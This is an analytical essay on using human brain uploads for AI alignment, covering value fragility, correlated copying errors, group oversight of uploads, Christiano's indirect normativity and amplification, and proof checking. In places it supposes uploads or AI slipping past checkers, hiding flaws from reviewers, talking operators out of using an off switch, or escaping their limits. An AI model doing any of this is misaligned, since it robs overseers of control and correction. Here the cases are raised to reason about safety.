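Neglecting a good can do more damage than the table shows, where the worst outcome is that the good gets nothing. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed a machine that gradually rearranges a world with limited resources, pursuing a goal that covers only some of the features people care about. They proved that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the goal will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could still reduce it to gain more of a feature the goal includes.

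The harm depends on how far the missing features can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume, roughly, that gains in some features can't make up for unlimited losses in another. They then show that if a missing feature can fall far enough, people's welfare must eventually drop below any given level.

Their example is a video recommendation service that pursues advertising revenue and engagement but neglects the variety of its videos and the wellbeing of its community. The total benefit rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. Early success would therefore be poor evidence that an upload's values were complete. An upload that had stopped caring about animals might do a lot of good for some years, and then cause them terrible suffering once it found something useful to take from them.

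Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of many factors rather than a sum. If ten factors each reached 80% of their ideal level, the future would have only about 11% of its ideal value. For it to have half, each factor would have to reach about 93%.

"No Easy Eutopia" points out that serious moral flaws have been normal throughout history, and that even the victims of slavery and other injustices often didn't recognise them as wrong. It also describes a future with a hundred billion happy, free people and very little suffering, which could still fall far short of what was possible if, for example, people treated digital minds as property or never settled beyond the solar system.

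These percentages use a demanding standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill define them so that if a future is worth 40% of the best one, people should prefer a 50/50 gamble between the best future and extinction. The two admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. A future worth 11% of the best could still be much better than the present, so missing most of the possible value wouldn't necessarily be a disaster in the ordinary sense.

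A narrow target can also be easy to hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, an upload that knew its copying might be flawed could look for its own blind spots, if it still wanted to find them.

### Reasons to think human values are sturdier

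If slight differences in values were always ruinous, people would have nearly as much to fear from one another as from uploads. Two decent researchers may disagree about whether freedom or happiness matters more, but neither would expect a world run by the other to be worthless. An upload that differs from its original by half a standard deviation on a given trait is closer to that original, on that trait, than most pairs of people are to each other.

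People also rarely pursue anything as hard as they can. They keep inconvenient promises, refuse to do some things whatever the benefits, and eventually have enough of most things they want. The argument for fragility applies best to an agent that ranks every possible world and tries to bring about the highest-ranked one, and an upload with ordinary human restraint would be safer than such an agent. But the plan is for uploads to help design advanced AI, which might pursue their slightly wrong values far harder than they would themselves.

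Concern for what other people want is another protection. If an upload has the wrong idea of a good life but wants others to live by their own ideas, its mistake will harm them much less. But this only works if the upload understands what they want and cares enough to spend resources on it.

Reflection might correct some errors too. People with slightly different starting points can reach the same view after thinking for long enough, so an upload that began a little too cautious might eventually recognize this and adjust. Nobody knows how often this would happen. An upload that had lost its sympathy for others might not see the loss as an error, even after a century of reflection.

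### What an upload would want for its original

Wyeth makes two claims about this kind of concern in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. Weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical upload cares at least a little about its original. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that an upload can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, so that it would act on the wishes the original had before uploading, even if those wishes gave no special importance to the upload's welfare.

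If the weak claim is true, an upload of an ordinary person that gained control of the world would protect its original and try to improve their life. It wouldn't take the original apart for raw materials or knowingly create a successor that would. Wyeth is confident of this, but he thinks the strong claim is approximately true only of some people. He doesn't believe he would scheme against his own original, and he half-seriously practises for this by not squashing bugs. He concedes that an upload might turn on an original who forced it to work constantly for no reward, and that torture could probably turn almost any upload against its original.

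A lot depends on how far a person's wishes are about their own life. Wyeth wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems himself. His upload would have the same wish about itself, and could satisfy it by solving the problems and leaving the original Wyeth with nothing to do. Someone who only wanted the problems solved would lose nothing if their upload solved them.

Even the strong claim would not be enough for a project that uses destructive scanning, because the original would be dead and the upload's affection for them would not protect anyone else. The upload must also care about the people and projects that the original cared about. Wyeth expects his upload to do so, and his list includes saving the world as well as protecting his family and friends. But he advocates aligning an AI with one person at a time and doesn't believe that there are general "human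 values" to align it with, so how everyone else fared would depend on that person's kindness.

Even slight concern for other people could make an enormous difference, because keeping everyone alive and comfortable would probably take only a tiny part of what an advanced civilisation could produce. In the table, if value is √(xy), spending 1% of resources on the neglected good raises the result from zero to 20% of the maximum.

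One of Wyeth's readers wanted more than survival, and feared that uploads who controlled whole galaxies might do terrible things with them or waste most of their potential. Wyeth replied that he was less worried about losing 10% or 20% of humanity's potential than about dying. He also expected the loss to be smaller than that, because most of his preferences have diminishing returns. If value grows with the square root of resources, someone who loses three-quarters of their resources keeps half the value.

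This is a reasonable answer to the worry about waste for anyone with similar preferences, though not for someone who thinks twice as many happy lives are twice as good. It doesn't answer the worry about cruelty, because a person who tortures others on a tiny fraction of the world's computers is still torturing them. Wyeth accepts that this would be a serious problem, and would address it by selecting the early uploads carefully and regulating what people can do to uploads.

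### Ordinary people with extraordinary power

In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley argues that an upload with human values may not be safe, because having human desires is very different from wanting other people's desires to be satisfied. Stalin had human desires, and people invented locks and the police because they are not aligned with one another. Even good parents are not completely selfless towards their children. Dearnaley thinks a being anyone could trust with absolute power would have to be more like an angel than a person.

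He also expects power to make people worse. Laws control people of ordinary ability fairly well, but an upload could think faster than the police, copy itself and perhaps make itself cleverer. A criminal with these advantages would be a disaster, and even a very moral person might become an autocrat who managed every detail of other people's lives. A virtual palace would not satisfy dictators, because they also want security, admiration and obedience, and have usually made too many enemies to retire safely.

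The history of autocrats is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who become autocrats are unusual to begin with, as Dearnaley partly acknowledges. A project could select conscientious researchers instead, but it would be judging them by how they had behaved with little power, and they might behave differently with a great deal of it. Testing the uploads against their originals wouldn't help, because the originals never had that power either.

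If power changed an upload in ways its original would have condemned, that would be value drift. But a person might have wanted to dominate others all along and never had the chance. Their upload could be dangerous even if it were a perfect copy and its values never drifted. Power would also tempt every upload in a similar way, so it could be another cause of correlated errors.

A reader of Wyeth's post raised much the same objection, describing a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people. The reader thought an AI perfectly aligned with such a person would threaten everyone's existence. Wyeth replied that this was a much smaller risk than unaligned AI. He would upload more than ten people at first, and perhaps everyone eventually. If a few turned out to be "evil sociopaths", the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

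That works as long as the decent uploads can see what the others are doing and are strong enough to stop them. It would fail quickly if one upload could copy itself into a vast population, a possibility that Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* raises. If one of fifty uploads and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber the other forty-nine after six days.

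Another reader worried that owners of private computers could do anything to the uploads on them without anyone finding out. Rulers in a democracy have to consider that an angry population might overthrow them, but uploads pose no such threat to someone who can switch them off. Wyeth thought it was too early to predict how a society of uploads would work, and expected people to put an enormous amount of thought into the problem once uploading became practical.

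Dearnaley doubts that uploads could keep order among themselves if they were free to improve their own minds, because whoever improved fastest would rule everyone else, including most other uploads. He would forbid the more dangerous improvements or attach conditions to them, such as a loss of mental privacy. He would also put uploads under a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest of them. Since this requires aligned AI to exist first, he concludes that people need aligned AI to make uploading safe, and that hoping for the reverse is a mistake.

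His argument is strongest against a society in which anyone can upload and enhance themselves. A small research team is easier to contain. If biological people controlled the computers and the saved copies, and nobody could alter an upload without permission from several others, the race he describes might never start. This would work only if the uploads couldn't talk or trick their way out of these limits, which becomes harder to ensure as they learn more.

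### One upload in control, a group or advisers

A single upload in control has nobody to correct it, so bad values in that one upload are enough for disaster. Correlation between uploads doesn't matter in this case, because there is only one. Handing control to a thousand copies of the same person would hardly reduce the risk, since all of them would start with the same errors.

Adding different people makes things worse if each of them can act alone. Suppose any one of fifty uploads could release a dangerous AI, and each has an independent 3% chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one wants to is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. Correlated errors would reduce this danger. If one common cause had a 3% chance of making all fifty want to, and otherwise none did, the chance of disaster would be only 3%.

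When the uploads have to agree before anything happens, a few dangerous members can't get their way without the rest, so almost all the remaining risk comes from errors that the members share. The table compares the chance of disaster under several arrangements. The 3% is only an illustration, and a well-chosen team should do better.

| Who can cause a disaster | Errors independent | One cause affects all uploads |
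|---|---|---|
| One upload in control | 3% | 3% |
| Any one of fifty uploads | 78% | 3% |
| Any majority of the fifty | Practically zero | 3% |
| One adviser, if checkers miss one harmful proposal in ten | 0.3% | 3% if the checkers have the same fault |

The two-goods example shows how much a group can gain from having different errors. Suppose the original values are √(xy), and one upload cares only about the first good while another cares only about the second. Either upload alone would produce a world of no value. If they have to agree and decide to split the resources equally, they will produce the best possible result, though neither wants it. If both uploads ignored the second good, they would agree immediately and produce nothing of value.

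Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly think that a society might reach an excellent future even if only some of its members have the right moral view, because those members could bargain with the rest. Bargaining works best for goods that can exist side by side. If a group divided the future into private shares, a cruel upload could do as it liked in its own share, so the members would also have to agree on rules for all the shares.

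Requiring agreement also lets members block good plans. If every decision had to be unanimous, one upload that had become too timid could stop the whole team while a rival laboratory finished its next system. A four-fifths majority rule would prevent this and still protect very well against a few dangerous members.

Uploads that only give advice can do harm only if a bad proposal gets past the people who check it. Biological checkers have never been uploaded, so they don't share the copying errors that uploading introduces. Uploaded checkers may miss the faults that most need catching. Suppose the checkers share half of the dangerous faults and always miss those, but catch nine in ten of the others. The risk from one adviser then falls from 3% to 1.65%, whereas it would fall to 0.3% if they shared none of the faults. A second set of checkers with the same blind spots would reduce the risk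 only to about 1.5%.

Advisers also leave other people free to change direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, in theory, people can benefit from a machine with an incomplete goal if they keep revising the goal as they see how the world changes. People who noticed that their uploaded advisers had neglected animals could likewise tell them to consider animals more.

The advisers' errors can be corrected only while their results are reversible. If the advisers design an AI that takes control and accepts no further correction, any error in its values becomes permanent, whether it came from a misaligned adviser or a well-meaning one's mistake. One misaligned adviser might be enough to cause this if it could hide a flaw that no checker understood. An AI that continued to accept correction would leave much more room for error.

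Fast uploads meant only to advise could also end up in control without anyone deciding that they should. Biological checkers could read only a tiny part of what fifty uploads wrote at 10,000 times normal speed, and if they approved the rest on trust, the uploads would in effect be making the decisions. Running the uploads at ten times normal speed would make checking much easier, but a century of research would then take ten years.

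## Whether faithful uploads would reach correct conclusions about alignment

A perfect upload would be no wiser than the original person. If fifty researchers would have misunderstood the alignment problem, faithful copies of them would probably misunderstand it too, though they would reach their wrong conclusions sooner. The plan therefore also depends on ordinary human researchers being able to get the answer right given enough time.

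### A century to think

Readers of the davidad dialogue disagreed about whether more time would be enough. One commenter thought that faster alignment researchers would not be enough to win. Another was surprised, and argued that a community of ordinary researchers given a hundred years should solve alignment if it can be solved. The first commenter replied that such a community would probably pick a "plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end of the century.

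Other readers asked whether this imaginary community consisted of typical alignment researchers, the most careful tenth of them, or many copies of one very cautious person. They also asked why anyone would have to build the AI at the end, and whether the commenter claimed to see dangers today that a whole community would still miss after a century. A pessimist need not claim this, because someone can know that people in a field tend to accept bad ideas without knowing which bad idea they will accept next.

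The pessimistic guess seems less strange when worked through with invented numbers. Suppose that over the century the uploads think of 1,000 designs for a safe AI, and only one would work. Their reviewers accept the good design 90% of the time and each bad design 1% of the time. On average they accept ten bad designs and 0.9 good ones, so a design that passes has only about an 8% chance of working. If a second, equally accurate group of reviewers made its mistakes independently, a design that passed both reviews would have an 89% chance of working. If the second group accepted the same bad designs as the first, the chance would stay at 8%.

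In most sciences, experiments eventually expose the bad ideas that got past the reviewers. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, that none of the difficulties make alignment impossible in principle. He imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work in practice. People at that time would presumably know which ideas work because they had seen the others fail.

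Uploads running at 10,000 times normal speed would finish a subjective century of work on their textbook in less than four calendar days, which would leave little time for experiments. If training a large AI system took three months, they would wait 2,500 subjective years for the result. Even a ten-minute program would take ten subjective weeks. At 100 times normal speed, the same century of work would take a calendar year and allow about a hundred times as many experiments, provided that no rival finished first.

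A century of thinking would probably be enough for any part of alignment that can be solved by thought alone, like much of mathematics. It is much less likely to be enough for the parts where people have historically needed events to prove them wrong.

One reader doubted that even good answers would make much difference. People already know one completely effective safety strategy, not building powerful AI, and they haven't adopted it. The uploads might likewise produce useful work that everyone ignored.

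### Making the uploads smarter

The pessimistic commenter still saw a use for uploading, because it should also make it possible to upgrade people. The commenter expected this to work, though not easily. Yudkowsky has given humanity similar advice about AI in general, which is to "back off and augment" instead of backing off to wait for a clever theory.

The mildest upgrade would not change the brain itself. Wyeth suggests running an emulation of a person about twenty seconds ahead to predict whether they will soon regret a step in their reasoning, and warning them before they take it. At 10,000 times normal speed, emulating those twenty seconds would take two thousandths of a second. A more ambitious upgrade could rebuild the mind. One of Wyeth's readers imagined minds built from scratch rather than copied from people, which could hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven,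 split into several personalities and merge again, and do advanced mathematics intuitively. Engineers might try to give an upload some of these abilities.

An upload with such abilities might well recognize that a plausible solution doesn't work, but changing it this much brings back the problem that faithful copying was supposed to solve. The reason to trust an upload is that its brain works like the brain of someone trustworthy, and every upgrade makes this less true. Tests that compare the upload with the original also become harder to interpret, because an enhanced upload is supposed to be different. If it stopped keeping its promises, it might have lost its conscience, or it might have understood something about promises that the original never could.

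The definition of value drift has the same problem, because it depends on what a well-informed original would endorse, and the original might be unable to follow the enhanced upload's reasoning however much information it had. Fresh, unenhanced copies could check small upgrades, but the more an upgrade helped, the less they could check.

Enhancement might also bring out copying errors that had done no harm before. A commenter in *superintelligence 22*, a later set of discussion notes on Bostrom's book, says that an emulation that had behaved exactly like the original but worked differently inside would become much less predictable once someone changed its surroundings or internal structure. Enlarging a slightly wrong model of the cortex could have effects that no test of the unenhanced version would reveal.

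Another reader was willing to trust a wiser version of himself as long as it stayed within the range that human evolution had produced. Outside that range, he expected what the novelist R. Scott Bakker calls "crash space", where people's instincts still seem to apply but no longer work. Someone else answered Yudkowsky's slogan by asking why augmented people would even consider the opinions or desires of everyone who came before them.

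Augmentation would at least start from a person with human values, and no one can be sure that a newly trained AI has those. But competition could push augmentation further than is careful. Wyeth's reader expected a company that used only uploaded humans to lose to a rival that built custom minds that even a genius would find unsettling. Wyeth replied that regulators could ban reckless modifications, or that uploads might learn to improve themselves with little change to their values. He also thought a small team of early uploads could perform a pivotal act before the race began. All of these would be easier if the early uploads already knew which modifications were safe.

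### A goal defined by an imaginary upload

An unenhanced upload might reach better conclusions if it had ideal conditions to think in. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) builds a proposal on this idea, using an upload that nobody would have to run. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what is valuable, rather than a list of values.

Christiano's version begins with a mathematical model of one person's brain. The modeled person is in an imaginary environment with an extraordinarily powerful computer and as much time as they need. They eventually settle on a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a score. The real AI's goal is to maximize U.

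*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this with defining a number as "how many primes there are below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰". The definition is exact, although nobody could do the count. Similarly, the AI could estimate the result of the imaginary process without running all of it, much as someone can guess what a friend would decide after thinking something over. A weak AI might infer only that the person would not want everyone dead, and it could infer more as it became more capable.

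Most of the safeguards against drift come from the imaginary person's surroundings. The person has no deadline, employer or rival laboratory, so they can leave the hard philosophical questions until they are ready. They are also cut off from the AI, which could otherwise try to influence them into choosing a U that was easy to satisfy. One reader called this the reverse of keeping an AI in a box, since here the person has to keep the AI out, and concluded that the imaginary process should take no input.

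In a later discussion, Christiano described how someone might improve themselves safely in conditions like these. They would take small steps, with the previous version approving each one, and start with the most obvious problems with their situation. He admitted that even these early choices depend on values, and that the approach stops helping once only hard questions remain.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every technical decision in the model is also an ethical decision. The designers might leave out hunger because it makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, but knowing what it is to go hungry is part of why people sympathise with others. The designers would also have to choose whose brain to use and how long to let it think. Each of these choices could change the result over centuries of subjective time, and nobody has any moral intuitions about how long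 the simulation should run.

The same essay compares the possible utility functions to a landscape whose highest peak is the best one. A thinker who only ever climbs might stop on a lower hill. The best function may be so much higher that anyone on a lower hill would notice it and keep going, but the essay argues against risking the future on that possibility. It also says that an AI maximising a nearly right function would probably behave very differently from one maximising the right one. As with an upload's own errors, the loss would be small only if the two functions were close for every outcome the AI could bring about, including worlds nobody has seen.

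Readers also objected that an AI might use up the whole universe computing exactly what the person would say. One critic compared delegating ethics to imaginary uploads to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon to study it. *an argument against indirect normativity* reports another objection that Christiano agreed was serious. The post withheld the details because its forum had banned the subject, but the replies discuss blackmail. Presumably, a person with unlimited computing power could model other powerful minds closely enough for one of them to make threats, and might give in and write that mind's wishes into U. One reply was that sensible people would refuse to bargain until they understood how to do it safely, but this only works if they recognise the danger before they meet it.

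Christiano claimed only that the proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously be terrible if an AI pursued it without restriction. He never thought it was adequate.

He later considered replacing the imaginary person with real people, whom the AI would protect while they worked out what they wanted. Every hour or so, each person would estimate how much of their value was lost by becoming who they now are. Once they were much wiser than the AI had been, they would also score its conduct. If the hourly losses are ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, and the final score is S, the AI's utility would be the product

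S(1 − ℓ₁)(1 − ℓ₂)…(1 − ℓₙ)

Christiano chose a product because no amount of later success can make up for a catastrophe. If the AI replaced someone with an obedient robot for even an hour, one factor would be zero, which would make the whole product zero.

The product also shows how small hourly losses must be for a person's value to survive a century of reflection. A century contains about 877,000 hours, so losing one millionth of that value each hour would leave only 42%, while losing a ten-millionth would leave 92%. Nobody could tell those two rates apart by asking people how they felt about the last hour. Christiano himself expected many problems with adding up losses this way.

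Real uploads would have worse working conditions than Christiano's imaginary person. They would have colleagues, operators and a deadline, and they would probably be running because someone outside was about to build a dangerous AI.

### Many researchers who each work for a day

Christiano's later work gave up the single thinker with unlimited time. His proposal for capability amplification starts with a fairly weak agent that people trust, such as an imitation of a person thinking for one day. Many copies work together on problems too hard for one, and engineers then train a new agent to match what the group can do. Copies of the new agent form the next group, and so on. Uploads without memory who pass notes to one another would be a version of the first step.

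Yudkowsky criticised the scheme in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI published in 2018 with Christiano's replies. He argued that a group of aligned agents need not be aligned as a whole. He compared the scheme to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a person who knows only English follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. The person can't use the room to order the food they like, because they don't know what the symbols mean. Similarly, workers who each work for only a day and pass on fragments of a calculation can't steer towards good results, however kind they are, if none of them can see what the results will be.

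He asked how workers who could just about learn algebra in a day would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that needs advanced calculus and has no simple everyday metaphor. They could do it by blindly operating a larger program that understood the subject, but then the values that mattered would be that program's, which nobody would have checked.

Christiano agreed that aligned parts are not enough, but replied that misalignment comes from particular processes that search for ways to achieve the wrong thing. He aimed to start with agents that contained no such process and combine them without creating one. He thought experiments should settle whether hard intellectual work can be broken into small pieces.

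The two also disagreed about what more thinking achieves. Yudkowsky imagined a neural network that plays Go slightly better when it runs for longer. Engineers could train a second network to reach the same level faster, but it wouldn't become a master if the first could never have become one, however long it ran. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a serious limit because he thought people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. This is the same disagreement as the one about a century of research, and organising the researchers more cleverly doesn't resolve it.

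Yudkowsky was more favourable to exact copies. He was willing to call Christiano or Shulman reasonably aligned, and thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do nice things. He calls a common problem in training AI "X-and-only-X". It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but very hard to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send signals to mobile phones. A perfect copy of a decent person avoids this problem because the person has no hidden extra behaviour to copy.

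How quickly this protection fades depends on the kind of error. If a copy were exactly like Christiano but five IQ points duller, Yudkowsky would still trust it not to hide radio transmitters in its programs. If the only evidence about a copy were that people couldn't tell it from a human in conversation, he would trust it with nothing, since it could do any harm that people can't detect. Copying errors in an emulation seem closer to the first case, because nobody would have optimised them to fool an examiner, while a network trained to imitate someone is closer to the second.

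Amplification repeats the copying many times, so errors can build up. If each of twenty rounds had an independent 1% chance of spoiling the agents' values, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one round did so. At 5% per round, the chance would be 64%. Later rounds would not correct the fault, because they would start from agents that already had it.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, and did not rely on it. In each round, a somewhat smarter agent would oversee the one in training and inspect how it reached its decisions, while engineers would look for situations in which the agent in training might behave badly. He considered both tasks hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about them. Still, in *Prize for probable problems*, he listed obstacles that might make the whole approach fail. Some parts of thinking may be too large to learn safely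 from one person and impossible to divide safely among many. Amplification itself may also make some errors larger.

### Arguments that corrupt values

An upload with plenty of time would eventually come across persuasive arguments for terrible conclusions. People talk themselves into cruel doctrines through reasoning that seems sound at every step, and a perfect copy of a person could do the same.

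A supporter of Christiano's approach sketched how one might prove that the values of a group of short-lived copies would not change. The supporter assumed that hardly any of the questions the outside world would ordinarily send them could change a person's values within an hour. Each copy spends an hour splitting its question into smaller ones for other copies. If an uncorrupted copy never deliberately turns a harmless question into a corrupting one, and if voting removes the rare accidents, then every question in the system is harmless and no copy's values change.

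This works well for some subjects. No Go position, or part of one, will turn anyone into a fanatic, and the same is true of most mathematical conjectures. The supporter thought this might also work for ordinary pages of text, since almost none can corrupt a reader in an hour.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about philosophy and AI, doubted that an uploaded person's reasoning would stay uncorrupted on the questions that matter. Someone with a model of the person and fairly crude software could search for a page of text that would corrupt them, and could use the system's answers to earlier, innocent-looking questions to help write it. The copies could also corrupt one another. To do work that takes years, short-lived copies have to pass on what they learn, so one copy could spread a false but thrilling philosophical insight to the rest.

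Voting would remove a mistaken insight of this kind if it arose by chance. But Dai worried that the person might have a natural tendency to find certain bad arguments convincing, or might acquire one from living in such a strange environment. Every copy would then tend to make the same mistake, even if 24 copies were briefed differently and met the arguments in different orders.

Dividing uploads into explorers and supervisors might help. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had imagined copies of a person keeping watch over one another, and one of his readers suggested locking some of them in a room to pursue a risky line of thought. Their supervisor would read the conclusion only if every explorer passed a lie-detector test while saying they had encountered nothing dangerous. This would catch an explorer who knew an idea was harmful and wanted to spread it, but not one who had sincerely come to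 believe the idea.

Dai concluded that a rigorous guarantee would require a deep understanding of metaphilosophy, the study of what makes philosophical reasoning go right or wrong. Without that understanding, he didn't see how anybody could show that a system would handle arguments it had never encountered. He was not optimistic about gaining it. Instructions in ordinary language would be too vague and would have to work on minds full of unknown weaknesses, while a formal language for philosophy seems very far off.

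### Whether philosophy has to come first

Dai made a similar point to Wyeth in the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. Wyeth believes a person's values may be about as complicated as their mind, in which case nobody can work out what the person wants without in effect running that mind. On this view, an upload is the natural successor to a human being.

Dai replied that this depends on a controversial view of ethics. If there are facts about the right way to turn a person's confused feelings and habits into consistent preferences, an AI could use those facts without copying anyone, and an upload might be a poor choice because it might lack the ability or desire to discover them. If there are no such facts, each person can only think until they make up their mind, so running an upload of them is the only way forward. Philosophers are far from agreeing on this, so Dai thought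 it unwise for an alignment plan to assume either answer.

Wyeth argued that his plan needs only some of the uploads to work out what they should value, or to build an AI that can. They would have plenty of time to do this once the immediate danger from AI had passed, and many people already live without knowing exactly what they ought to want. If none of the uploads could ever find out, he thought, the situation would be rather hopeless under any plan. At worst, a project would have to choose the first uploads for their skill in philosophy, so that they didn't make a misconception permanent.

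But if philosophers were chosen, their views would not represent humanity's, and many people would object to giving them such influence. Dai preferred to pause AI for decades, enhance human intelligence, and build a philosophically competent AI adviser only after solving metaphilosophy. Wyeth would welcome a pause but doesn't expect a very long one, since enforcing it gets harder as computers get cheaper. He also doesn't know how to build a safe adviser of that kind unless it is in effect an upload.

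When Wyeth said he was mainly trying not to die, Dai answered that even this goal is unclear. On some theories of physics, a person always survives in some branch of the universe, and if most copies of a person live in simulations, the person's survival depends mostly on what the simulators want. An AI that took such ideas seriously when they were false could waste vast resources bargaining with beings that don't exist. Wyeth said the possibility of living forever in some other branch didn't make him drive recklessly.

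Wyeth has the stronger argument about emergencies, since people regularly prevent disasters without a complete theory of value. Dai's objection becomes much stronger when uploads have to tell an AI what to do with the whole future, because then they can't leave the difficult cases for later. A plan that relies on Wyeth's answer should therefore ensure that the uploads' early decisions leave later ones open.

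### Whether careful thinkers end up in the same place

Christiano hopes that people will converge on good enough answers, though something would have to make them converge. In mathematics, a proof can force everyone to agree, but Carlsmith doubts that anything comparable exists for values.

Carlsmith examines the view that people ought to value whatever an idealised version of them would value, someone with more knowledge, time and clarity. But a person can be idealised in many ways, and the resulting versions may value different things. One version of a researcher might spend a century alone with books, and another might spend it arguing with copies of themselves. If they came to different conclusions, the researcher would need a further standard to choose between them, and different idealised selves might recommend different standards. Carlsmith guesses that people's conclusions would be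 fairly sensitive to where they started. He thinks that people ultimately have to take responsibility for choosing, with whatever advice from imagined wiser selves they find useful.

Christiano agreed that idealisation doesn't work as a definition of what is good, though he considered it a useful guide for people too busy avoiding disaster to think properly. He also pointed out that most people have conflicting desires, and that different ways of improving someone could strengthen different desires. Similarly, in a group, the first rules about who may speak can decide who eventually wins.

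One reader defended passing hard questions to a better-placed version of oneself by starting from ordinary cases. Someone who is cold and exhausted should rest before doing philosophy, and with more money they might fly in experts for a conference. Nobody does these things expecting worse conclusions. The argument is persuasive for rest and conferences, but less so for a century of life as software, which differs from anything people have tried and found helpful.

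The uploads' social life would also matter. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a discussion of another design for a moral AI, praises Christiano's 2012 proposal for assuming less about the nature of ethics. But it adds that people's moral opinions seem to depend heavily on the status contests they take part in, some of which reward people for refusing to reconsider. Carlsmith imagines an idealised self that stands outside society and no longer cares much about its rank, whereas fifty uploads in an institute would each have a reputation to protect.

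Agreement among uploads could mean that they had discovered something any careful thinker would accept, or only that they had begun with similar opinions and admired the same colleagues. Uploading a more varied group of people would help distinguish between these explanations. If a devout farmer, a lawyer and an alignment researcher all reached the same conclusion through different reasoning, that would be better evidence for it than unanimity among alignment researchers. If they never agreed, some might have made mistakes, or there might be no single answer.

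### Proofs and judgements

People could verify some of the uploads' conclusions without having to judge the uploads themselves. A proof checker is a fairly simple program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. The result doesn't depend on the author's character or on how many centuries of drift preceded the proof. Biological people could use a checker to verify in minutes a proof that took uploads a subjective decade to find.

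This is a strong reason to ask uploads for proofs wherever possible. But a proof checker only establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, so someone still has to decide whether the statement means the AI is safe.

Suppose the uploads prove that an AI will never interfere with its off switch, and the checker confirms the proof. If their definition of interference covers only damage to the switch, the AI could still talk its operators out of pressing it. A proof about Yudkowsky's Rubik's cube program could also show that it solves every cube without ruling out that it sends signals to mobile phones. A proof's assumptions can also be false. It might assume that the computer does exactly what its program specifies, but real chips heat up, make errors and leak radio waves.

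Uploads with a shared blind spot are much more likely to go wrong here than in the proof itself:

| Conclusion | How outsiders can check it | What a blind spot shared by all the uploads could do |
|---|---|---|
| A proof follows from its assumptions | Run a proof checker | Almost nothing, if outsiders wrote the checker |
| A small AI system will behave as predicted | Do the experiment | Lead the uploads to propose the wrong experiments |
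| The definition of "safe" covers everything that matters | Read it and think of exceptions | Leave the same danger out of every definition |
| A new moral view is an improvement on the old one | Judge the reasons for it | Make every upload approve the same mistake |

Better proof checking can't make up for a bad definition. If the uploads' proofs were sound 90% of the time and their definitions were right 70% of the time, independently, 63% of their safety results would be reliable. A perfect proof checker would raise this only to 70%. Voting would help with the 30% of cases where the definitions were wrong only if the uploads got them wrong in different ways.

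Finding the right definition can take decades, as it did in Dai's own field, cryptography. Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Researchers gradually refined the vague idea of a secure system into today's precise definitions, one of which allows for an attacker who can choose messages and see them decoded. According to Dai, all the earliest deployed public-key systems turned out to be breakable, although later ones grew out of them. He expects alignment to be harder still, because its concepts are harder to define and its experiments harder to run. He also warns that ideas in roughly the right area could do more harm than no ideas, by making people feel safe enough to go ahead.

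A century might be long enough for a similar process if the uploads had determined opponents. Cryptographers had rivals who wanted to break their systems and published the results. A project could ask some of its uploads to spend their careers attacking the others' definitions, and reward them for succeeding. The attackers would still think like humans, though, and a powerful AI built to satisfy the definition might find kinds of failure that humans wouldn't think of.

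Operators could measure part of this weakness by slipping designs with known flaws into the uploads' work. If the uploads caught 95 out of 100, that would be encouraging evidence that they can spot those kinds of flaws. It would be little evidence about kinds that neither the uploads nor anyone outside had thought of, since operators couldn't plant those.

The outcome also depends on what the uploads must deliver on the last day. The pessimist's century ends in disaster because someone builds an AI from whatever looks best at the time. A team that must hand over a design will do so even if the design is bad. If it could instead report that it has proved a great deal but still doesn't know what "safe" should mean, people outside would at least have a reason to wait, provided the rival laboratories were willing to wait too.
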